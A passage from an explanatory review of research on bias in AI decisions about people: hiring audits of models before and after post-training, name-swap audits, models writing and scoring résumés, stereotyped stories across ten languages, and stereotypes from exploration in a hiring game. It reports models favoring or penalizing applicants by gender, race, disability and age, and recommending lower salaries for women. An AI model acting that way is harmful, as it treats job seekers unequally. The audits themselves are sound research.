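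An algorithm designed to maximize profit can charge minority borrowers more without any hostility. A lender earns more from people who are less likely to compare offers, so if those people disproportionately belong to one group, the most profitable prices will be higher for that group. The working paper discusses such strategic pricing and notes that US law does not allow it to result in discrimination. The paper's comparison of two kinds of business also doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms, because traditional lenders use software too, and online applicants may differ from branch customers.

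### What the comparisons with people support

The strongest evidence for preferring a tool to a person concerns accuracy in bail decisions. A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan supports the view that judges make avoidable errors in these decisions. Courthouse News reports that he estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Many judges may not make such mistakes.

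The advantage is smaller in some other comparisons. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. These participants had no courtroom experience and no stake in the outcome, so the result is weaker evidence about judges than about COMPAS.

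People also do not necessarily follow a tool or correct it well. A large randomized trial cited in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found that giving judges risk scores had little effect on whom they detained, so the simulated gains in New York may not occur in real courtrooms. In the health program, doctors made the final decision for many patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores, at the program's actual rates, would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%, so the choice of what to predict mattered far more than the doctors' judgment.

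None of this evidence supports the argument that broad training data makes AI less biased. The New York algorithm was trained on five years of one city's court files, a far narrower range of information than any judge has learned from. Its advantage came from weighing the same few facts consistently across hundreds of thousands of cases with recorded outcomes.

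## What post-training changes in decisions about people

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, could change the model's decisions about people, whatever it learned in pre-training. Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, so researchers can give the two versions the same hiring decisions and compare the results. They share the same pre-training data, so the breadth of that data cannot explain a difference between them.

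### Ten models before and after

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten such pairs as part of an audit of 29 models. For each of 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of US employment, they generated 100 candidates with random education, work experience, grades and skills. They produced eight versions of each candidate's résumé, with a short block of personal details stating whether the candidate was male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. Each model was then given 400 pairs of résumés per occupation, always from two different candidates, and picked one person from each pair, making 70,800 choices in total.

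The candidates in a pair differed in qualifications as well as group, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

ln[P(first chosen) / P(second chosen)] = sum of (weight × difference between the candidates).

Each qualification and each group has its own weight. In the 20 post-trained models, being a woman had a weight of 0.119. Since e^0.119 ≈ 1.13, these models chose a woman 13% more often than an otherwise identical man when the two competed (about 53 times in 100, against 47 for the man). They chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White candidates (52 against 48), and disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability (48 against 52). An extra year of education had a weight of 0.122, so being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, and being Black helped about as much as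 eight extra months. Having a disability hurt a candidate about as much as having six and a half fewer months of education.

All 20 models favored women and 18 favored Black candidates, but some favored disabled candidates while others penalized them. The average disability penalty rose with the share of disabled workers in an occupation, from a fitted estimate of about 4% where that share was smallest to 9% where it was largest.

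In the audit's ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training multiplied the weights for women and Black candidates by about five and the penalty for disability by 2.5. The pairs come from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, and the models in each pair have the same design. Half of the pairs are Qwen models, so one company's methods strongly affect the average. Comparing all 20 post-trained models with the nine base models would mix the effect of post-training with differences between companies, because the 20 include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose base versions are not public.

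### Models that barely respond to qualifications

The base models barely responded to qualifications either, so these results don't show that broad pre-training produces fair models and post-training makes them less fair. In an otherwise even contest, an extra year of work experience raised a candidate's chance from 50% to 52% with a base model, and to 60% with its post-trained version. A model that chooses almost at random will usually show small gaps between groups, as the coin toss did in the invented applicant pool.

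Random choices shrink every weight in a regression like this one. If a program bases half of its choices on the résumés and makes the rest at random, all its weights fall by roughly half, although the relative importance of each factor is unchanged. Dividing each group's weight by the weight of a qualification removes most of this effect. The table shows these ratios, calculated from the published estimates for the ten pairs.

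| | Weight, base | Weight, post-trained | Ratio | Years of education, base | Years of education, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
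| Grades one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 5.1 |

Most of the fivefold increase disappears by this measure. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by only 10% to 14% relative to education, which could easily be chance, and by 40% to 50% relative to grades. The disability penalty shrank by 25% to 44% relative to every qualification in the regression.

Post-training lowered a disabled applicant's odds of being chosen over an equally qualified rival, but it also made the models respond more to everything in the file. Because the base models responded less to everything, their small gaps are weak evidence that learning from broad text makes a model fair.

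### The comparison with employers

Wang and colleagues compare their results with the pooled field experiments on human hiring. In this comparison, the figure for Black candidates is 9% instead of 8% because they averaged the models' separate estimates.

| | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
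| Disabled candidates, compared with others | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

On these figures, the models treated applicants more equally than employers did by race and disability, but less equally by gender. The result for race depends on the benchmark. At the large US companies that Kline and colleagues studied, Black applicants received 8% fewer responses. The models' gap is about as large, but it favors Black applicants. For disability, another field experiment found a smaller penalty from employers, 26%, which is still far above the models' average.

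The models in the audit also read résumés that stated race and gender outright, whereas employers in the field experiments had to infer them from names. A list of personal details that includes race is unusual on a US résumé, and it may have prompted the models to respond as they had learned to do with questions about discrimination.

The form of the decision also affects the size of the models' gaps, more than their direction. The models had to choose one of two candidates, so one candidate's gain was the other's loss, but an employer can call back both applicants or neither. When a woman wins about 53% of choices against an equally qualified man, he wins 47%, so she is chosen about 13% more often. If she and an identical man each competed against the same equally qualified man, she would still win about 53% of the time but he would win 50%, a difference of about 6%.

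### Training data and internal signals

To find out why the results for disability differed, Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the audit with fully open training data. The data contains about 2.15 million examples, of which 110,295 concern safety. The researchers used a language model to identify the safety examples that mention gender, race or disability, and its labels matched human labels at least 97% of the time.

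Gender came up in 5.8% of the examples, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The differences were larger among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability had 22% fewer than gender and 33% fewer than race. Among examples that advocated equal standing for a group, disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

The researchers suggest that this imbalance helps explain the disability penalty. The evidence is thin because it covers only three groups in one dataset. More of the equality content was about race than gender, yet women gained the larger advantage across the ten pairs. A direct test would be to add examples about disability, repeat the post-training and check whether the penalty shrinks.

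The researchers also looked inside Olmo-3-32B, which processes a prompt in a series of layers. They changed one label on the first résumé, for instance from male to female, and calculated at each layer how far the change pushed the model toward choosing that candidate. They averaged the results over 1,770 pairs and compared the model before and after post-training. At the final layer, post-training changed this effect by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, the change for disability was slightly positive, at +0.049. The final layer determines the answer, so its figures add little to what the model's choices already show. The groups diverge in the deeper layers, but the comparison does not explain why.

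In the regressions, post-trained models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills had a weight of 0.19 for a White man without a disability and 0.32 for an otherwise identical woman. When a résumé listed no work experience, and therefore no evidence of these skills, the advantage for women shrank and the penalty for disabled candidates grew.

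Economists have described similar behavior in human evaluators, who use group membership to infer what a file leaves out. An evaluator who believes that a group faces more obstacles may read a credential as a sign of greater ability when a member of that group holds it. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate. The candidates were invented, so the inferences can't be checked against job performance.

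### Audits that change only the name

Gao and colleagues signaled race with names instead of stated labels, in an audit modeled on Kline and colleagues' field experiment. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, job history, age and gender, and differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. Each of 14 models played an HR manager and answered "yes" or "no" to one applicant at a time, at a setting meant to remove randomness.

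Only the pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so its gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names.

In the table, a positive number means the model favored White names or men, and a negative number means it favored Black names or women. The models appear in the paper's order of release.

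| Model | Accepted | Race gap, points | Pairs with different answers | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
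| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The race gaps in the other four could be due to chance. Of the 12 models in this group with gender results, ten favored women and two had no clear gap.

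Names may have affected individual decisions even though the average gap was near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 11.7% of the pairs, split almost evenly between the two directions. It accepted only 13% of applications, so when it accepted at least one applicant in a pair, it rejected the other about three times in five. Some of these differences may come from randomness that the setting did not remove.

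The reversal over time depends on GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model in the audit. Other models of that period already differed from one another. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) cites one study in which GPT-4 disadvantaged African Americans and another in which Claude 2 favored them. GPT-3.5 also accepted nearly everyone, so its gap of 2.12 percentage points meant only about 2% fewer acceptances for Black names, compared with 8% fewer responses in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

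Gao and colleagues propose that post-training first replaced a preference for White names, learned from the pre-training text, with a preference for Black names, then moved models toward neutrality as the methods matured. OpenAI's models fit this account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names. Many of the later models are small or inexpensive versions, and none is a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini also differ in size and pre-training data, as well as in post-training.

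The researchers also suggest that one mechanism shifted how models treat both race and gender, because models that favor Black names also tend to favor women. But the correlation in the table is only about 0.3, and it disappears without GPT-3.5.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used names and matched pairs to test open models from ten developers before and after post-training. In each trial the model chose between two applicants, and the study varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. On average, post-training raised that applicant's chance of being chosen by 1.5 percentage points if the name signaled a Black applicant and by 1.1 if it signaled a woman. Wang and colleagues' weights imply increases of 1.9 and 2.5 points, respectively, when the two applicants' chances are otherwise equal.

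Gemma 3 and Granite 4 account for nearly all of the average change in the racial gap. Their base versions favored White names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training left almost no gap. Both base models responded very weakly to qualifications, so a weak response to qualifications does not guarantee a small racial gap. In Olmo 3, post-training removed a 2-point advantage for Black names. The internal measurements with stated labels had instead shown a shift in favor of Black candidates in a model of the same family.

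Bone and colleagues found that post-training most consistently changed how models treated applicants' age. It increased the penalty for applicants over 45, compared with those under 35, by 3.6 points on average, and in eight of the ten models. In Olmo 3, the penalty rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during the first step of post-training, when the model learns from example answers, and changed little afterward. Part of the penalty may reflect an inference about careers, since the older applicants held the same kinds of jobs as the younger ones despite having graduated many years earlier.

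The models also agreed with one another more after post-training. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about who was qualified. After post-training, this share averaged 20.1% for the older applicants and 14.5% for the younger ones.

Not every audit finds a gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect of names.

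### Stereotypes that persist while choices change

These shifts seem to conflict with Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training leaves stereotypes largely in place. Similarly, in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), post-training raised the expertise in models' answers but mostly did not change which groups ranked higher. *Aligning to What?* (2025) also reports that training on human preferences had little effect on covert bias, measured by the traits that models associate with speakers of African American English.

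Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. Yahia and colleagues measured which of two sentences a model finds more probable, and the hiring audits measured which candidates a model selects. Suppose a stereotype lowers a candidate's score by 0.05, and post-training teaches the model to add 0.13 whenever a résumé states the candidate's group. The score rises by 0.08 overall, although the stereotype is as strong as before. Post-training adjusts a model according to its answers, so it may do little to weaken an association that rarely affects those answers. This explanation is a conjecture, because neither research team measured both quantities in the same model.

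If it is right, an advantage in one kind of decision may not carry over to another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert. The estimates were higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, which favored women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, estimated $899 more for the male versions as an ordinary recruiter.

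Part of this gap came from wording, because the female versions used phrases such as "people manager" where the male versions used "technical lead." In a follow-up with identical wording, three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter still gave higher estimates when the name, title and pronouns were male. Only one did so in the role of a senior expert.

### Unequal treatment or redress

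People who accept these measurements can still disagree about whether a gap in favor of a disadvantaged group is a fault. Gao and colleagues think it is, because they believe a screener that systematically favors either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. They consider the later models' preference for Black names no more acceptable than GPT-3.5's preference for White ones.

The US Justice Department made a similar argument in April 2026, when it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination." According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the department argued that the law "compels discrimination" because developers liable for disparate impact would have to adjust their models' outputs by race and sex. It also argued that the law "authorizes discrimination" by exempting systems whose sole purpose is to widen a pool of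 applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that xAI had objected to the same exemption.

Colorado replaced the law in May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). It was still a target of federal policy in July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The lawsuit was about a statute, not a measured gap, but under the department's reasoning, a model's preference for Black applicants would count as discrimination.

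Others hold that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) proposes measuring "desired group discrimination" in language models. In a test described in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), the question is whether any group should get extra career services to help its members become property appraisers, and the answer marked correct is Black Americans. Colorado's exemption rested on a similar idea. Both the test question and the exemption concern help that people receive before anyone is selected, so someone can support such help without wanting race to decide between two identical applicants.

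The models' measured preferences are poorly targeted as a remedy for human discrimination. Women, who already have a slight advantage in the pooled field experiments, receive the largest preference from the models. Disabled applicants, who face the largest human penalty, receive no preference on average, and post-training makes the models less favorable to older applicants. The preference may also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that small open models gave non-White candidates lower scores when an advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit." None of these audits shows that a developer chose which groups the models would favor.

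The case for redress is stronger across a whole labor market than in a single decision. Suppose half of all large employers used models that gave Black applicants 8% more positive responses, while recruiters at the other half gave them 8% fewer. Black and White applicants would receive about the same number of positive responses overall. Someone who judges fairness by total opportunities could call this an improvement, but someone who judges each decision separately would find unfair decisions at both kinds of employer. If every employer switched to such models, the balance would disappear and White applicants would be at a disadvantage everywhere.

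## Stereotypes in the text and images models produce

The audits above measured whom models select. Models also write résumés, stories and summaries about people and draw pictures of them, often filling in an age, job or personality that the user did not specify. This output doesn't select or reject anyone, so whether it counts as biased depends on the baseline it is compared with.

Suppose women make up 15% of a country's engineers but only 10% of the engineers in stories people write. If 12% of the engineers in a model's stories are women, that share is 3 points below the workforce and 38 points below equal shares, but the model stereotypes slightly less than human authors do. Only the comparison with human authors tests whether AI is less biased than people. The workforce is the better baseline when readers take the output as a description of the world, and equal shares are the better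 baseline when a developer wants no job to look closed to anyone. When a model writes résumés for real applicants, two people who supply the same facts should get equally good ones.

### Women as younger than men

Some stereotypes follow real differences in who does which job, but the portrayal of working women as younger than working men does not match census data, which show no general age gap. For a 2025 article in *Nature*, Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan analyzed more than 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr, YouTube and similar sites. The women consistently appeared younger than the men, especially in well-paid, high-status occupations, according to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*. The researchers found the same slant in image databases that developers use for training,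 and in nine language models, which reflect billions of words of text.

Researchers had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical male or female names. The women in these résumés were younger and less experienced than the men. When ChatGPT rated the résumés, it gave older men the highest marks.

The unfairness arose before the screening, when ChatGPT started from the same information and invented longer careers for men than for women. Preferring more experienced candidates is reasonable, so even an unprejudiced screener who read those résumés would favor the men. The experiment probably overstates the effect on real applicants, who usually supply their own work history and so leave a model less to invent.

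The online images are a partial human benchmark, because people made and posted most of them. A direct benchmark would be résumés that people write from the same names and job titles. The images also affect what people believe. In an experiment that Walsh describes for the University of California, about 500 participants searched Google Images, half for occupations and half, the control group, for unrelated things such as apples or guitars. Participants who saw women doing a job guessed a significantly lower average age for people in that job than the control group did.

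Averaging cannot remove this error because film databases, encyclopedias, photo sites and written text all share it. A model that learns from all of them has little to correct it. Guilbeault also criticizes AI companies for relying on filters that block material flagged as stereotypical. These filters can miss a bias that involves age and gender together, because no single résumé of a 32-year-old woman is objectionable.

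Image generators have less room to stay neutral than text models. A sentence about an engineer can leave out age, gender and skin color, but a realistic portrait has to give the engineer a particular appearance. Girrbach and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's output tends to follow the gender imbalances in related training pictures, but they did not establish whether it exaggerates them. Testing that would require comparing the share of women in its images of each job with their share in the training pictures and in the workforce.

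### Résumés that models write and then score

*Automating Inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on November 16, 2026, tested newer models on résumé writing and evaluation separately. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) and Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026) describe the experiment. The researchers had six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2) write 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, with 60 per model for each occupation. They randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt and kept everything else the same. Models then scored the résumés and recommended salaries.

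The women's résumés more often emphasized friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess the assigned gender from the remaining words. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing if half of the résumés were for women.

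Hiding names from a screening program may therefore not hide an applicant's gender if a model wrote the résumé. But men and women may also describe themselves differently when they write their own. The 81% figure shows that models add a gender signal when requests are otherwise identical. A similar classifier trained on human-written résumés would show whether people add more.

Women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, and about as much higher in occupations where women hold more than 80%. Across all the occupations, the gap nearly disappeared. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. He recommends auditing each occupation separately, since a system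 can look fair on average without being fair in any one job.

Employers' gender biases also canceled out on average in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, so a near-zero average is no evidence that models are fairer than employers. To compare the two, researchers would have to send both the same applications and calculate the gender gap for each occupation.

The researchers also simulated a first round of screening. In the occupations with the fewest women, a woman's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. A small difference in scores can produce this gap because many applicants are close to the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer keeps the top half, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between two groups' average scores leads to a 4.8-point difference in their pass rates.

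Part of the scoring gap came from the wording of the résumés and part from the gender label itself, since models sometimes scored an identical document differently when the researchers changed only the label. A woman could thus lose twice, once when a model wrote her résumé and again when a model scored it. (Models can also favor résumés that they wrote themselves, which is a separate problem.)

When gender was stated, models recommended salaries that were 1.6% lower for women on average across occupations, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In the occupations with the widest real pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. Carrasco Farré notes that the average difference is far below the actual pay gap. Still, a worker who asks for less on a model's advice loses money. When the PNAS researchers signaled gender with names instead of labels, five of the six models still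 recommended less for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 did the opposite. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT also found salary advice that varied with gender, in 86,000 AI responses.

Asking the models for gender neutrality changed very little here, although Altman's first reason for optimism was that users can tell a model to ignore certain factors. Asking the models to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, an increase about seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations. Giving the models detailed information about an applicant's education and experience reduced the differences between the résumés they wrote for men and women, but the bias in scoring remained.

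The results look milder than earlier ones from what appears to be the same project. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) registered a plan with three conditions, in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or nothing about gender. In a seminar abstract with the same title, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminate against women, and more so when they both write and screen the résumés. The difference may come from newer models, though a different mix of occupations could also have changed the average.

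The near-zero average also differs from Wang and colleagues' audit, in which all 20 post-trained models favored women. Those models chose between two invented candidates with fixed qualifications, whereas the PNAS researchers had models score résumés that models had written. Both studies were conducted in English, covered US jobs, and involved no real hiring decisions.

### How names change summaries and replies

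A recruiter with hundreds of applications may read only a model's summary of each one. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether the applicant's name affects such summaries. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from work histories and standard US government descriptions of job tasks, and matched them with real job postings. They gave each résumé eight different names, which signaled a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four older models (GPT-4o-mini and small or medium-sized versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma) wrote 982,656 summaries. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant's experience fitted the job.

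Names made almost no difference on coarse measures. Average length varied by less than one word between groups, and average positivity varied by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The facts also stayed largely the same. The evaluative sentence varied more, mostly in a few extreme cases and especially with the three openly available models.

The researchers ran every version twice to separate the effect of names from the models' ordinary randomness. Two summaries under different names shared slightly fewer words than two under the same name, so the name had some effect.

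Nghiem and colleagues then had a language model make hiring judgments from the summaries. The changes in wording made its decisions less stable but did not consistently favor any group. Such a system would pass an audit of average gaps between groups, even though an applicant might have succeeded under another name. To compare the model with people, recruiters would need to summarize the same résumés under different names, and repeat some summaries to measure their own inconsistency.

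OpenAI's 2024 study of usernames found that, on average, names had very little influence on an older ChatGPT's replies. That average could also hide larger effects in stories or career advice, because most everyday requests give a name little chance to matter.

### Stories in ten languages

Multiple-choice tests of bias have become too easy for leading models. A version of Claude Opus scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used test in which models answer questions about people from different groups. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write stories instead. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as an age group or religion, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 characteristics with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts per language. The researchers, most of whom work for the AI-testing company Giskard, gave the prompts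 to 23 models in ten languages and collected about 650,000 stories.

Three language models then extracted the main character's other characteristics from each story. The researchers looked for pairs of characteristics that appeared together more than chance would explain, and measured their strength by the lift:

lift = share with characteristic *b* among characters with *a* / share with *b* among all characters.

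If 10% of all characters live in the countryside but 30% of farmers do, the lift from farming to rural life is 3. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. This threshold can miss stereotypes about common characteristics. For example, if 60% of all characters were women, the lift from nursing to women would be only 1.7 even if the model made every nurse a woman. The researchers might still detect the link by starting from women and counting nurses.

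The researchers found 1,580 associations and had 247 people in the UK rate them. About eight people rated each association, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, along with roughly 200 harmless ones. All 23 models linked non-binary people with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish people with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

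Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users rated more highly produced slightly more harmful associations. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

Le Jeune and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much training text a language has and how stereotyped models' stories in that language are. If stereotypes came mainly from too little training text, models should produce fewer of them in languages with more text, and the result doesn't support that idea. But the study covered only ten languages, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and the test could easily miss a moderate one.

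The content of the stereotypes did depend on the language. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. Models linked rural life to illiteracy almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. Where the differences were statistically significant, models usually produced more harmful associations about a group in languages whose speakers include it as a protected minority. The models seem to have learned many local prejudices from data in many languages, and they reproduce these prejudices in the matching language instead of averaging them out.

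The human raters judged associations but did not write stories, so the results do not show whether people would stereotype less than the models. All the raters lived in the UK, so they may misjudge what is harmful in Hindi or Arabic. Their ratings broadly agreed with the models' ratings (rank correlation 0.62). The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful than the raters did, and rated gender stereotypes as more harmful. Fairness research and safety training have long emphasized gender.

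## Biases with no source in human prejudice

Models learned most of the stereotypes described so far from text, pictures or records that people made. A decision-maker can also form a stereotype from a few lucky or unlucky results, even about a group that nobody has described before. Better training data would not prevent this, because the misleading evidence comes from the decision-maker's own choices.

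### How chance becomes a stereotype

An employer learns how well people do a job only by hiring them. An employer who wants good results today will favor whichever group has done well so far, and will learn little about the others. Computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploration (trying uncertain options) and exploitation (repeating what has worked).

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, used simulations to show that a sensible learner can acquire false beliefs this way. The simulated learner chose 40 times among four groups whose members all helped it 90% of the time. It counted each group's successes *S* and failures *F*, and began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. Its estimate of a group's success rate was then

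(S + 1) / (S + F + 2).

Before each choice, the learner randomly drew a plausible success rate for each group and picked the group with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The ranges it drew from narrowed as evidence accumulated.

The table applies the rule to an invented series of vacancies for doctors, veterinarians and psychiatrists, which the employer treats as similar jobs. Applicants come from four fictional groups, and every applicant has a 90% chance of success. The percentages are the chances that the employer picks someone from each group for the next vacancy.

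| Latest result | Tufa | Aima | Reku | Weki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hires yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A Tufa doctor fails | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| An Aima veterinarian succeeds | 7% | 47% | 23% | 23% |
| An Aima psychiatrist succeeds | 5% | 57% | 19% | 19% |
| Three more Aimas succeed | 2% | 73% | 12% | 12% |

The employer now estimates the success rate at 86% for Aimas and 33% for Tufas. The Tufa doctor had only a one-in-ten chance of failing, but the employer will rarely hire another Tufa, so it will probably not discover the mistake. Rekus and Wekis also lose out, although none of them has failed, because the employer has never tried them.

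The mistake doesn't reduce the employer's expected number of successful hires, which is 36 out of 40 whichever groups it chooses. A million more records of Aima doctors would not correct its view of Tufas.

### People in the hiring game

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske tested this explanation in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, an online experiment with 1,310 people. Participants advised the mayor of fictional Toma City on whom to hire and earned money for each successful hire. The 20 jobs fell into four classes, by how much competence and warmth (roughly, trustworthiness) people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers high on competence only, childcare aides high on warmth only, and janitors low on both. Candidates from every group had a 90% chance of success in every job. Some participants made their own choices, while others watched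 the mayor choose at random.

Participants who made their own choices concentrated each group in particular jobs. Afterwards, they saw larger differences between the groups in trustworthiness and competence than the participants who had watched the mayor did. One participant gave Aimas mostly jobs like doctor and Rekus mostly jobs like janitor, then rated Aimas warm and competent and Rekus neither.

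In a follow-up with 807 people, participants spread their hires more evenly across groups when they received a bonus for variety, when success was rarer, or when some groups were randomly unavailable. Each change either reduced what participants gave up by trying another group or forced them to try one, so the results support the explanation.

### Language models in the same game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the game to language models. In each of 40 rounds, the prompt gave a job title and listed four applicants: one Tufa, one Aima, one Reku and one Weki. The model named a group and was immediately told whether the hire had earned a point. The conversation kept the earlier rounds but included no other information about the applicants. The researchers ran 30 games for each model and style of prompt.

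Their main measure, the stratification index, is based on entropy, which describes how widely a group's hires are spread. If *p* is the share of the group's hires in a job class, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum covers the four classes. The index is 2, the highest possible entropy, minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged over all games.

| Where a group's hires fall | Entropy | Index |
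|---|---|---|
| Evenly in four classes | −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 | 0 |
| Evenly in two classes | −2 × ½ × log₂ ½ = 1 | 1 |
| All in one class | −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 | 2 |

Random assignment usually produces an index above 0, because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly among the four classes. For example, a group with four, three, two and one hires in the classes has an index of 0.15.

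The next table gives the main results. To help interpret the index, the last column shows what share of a group's hires would have to be in one class to produce each value, if the rest were split evenly among the other three.

| Decision-maker | Index | Equivalent share in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 | 78% |
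| Leading models, average | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

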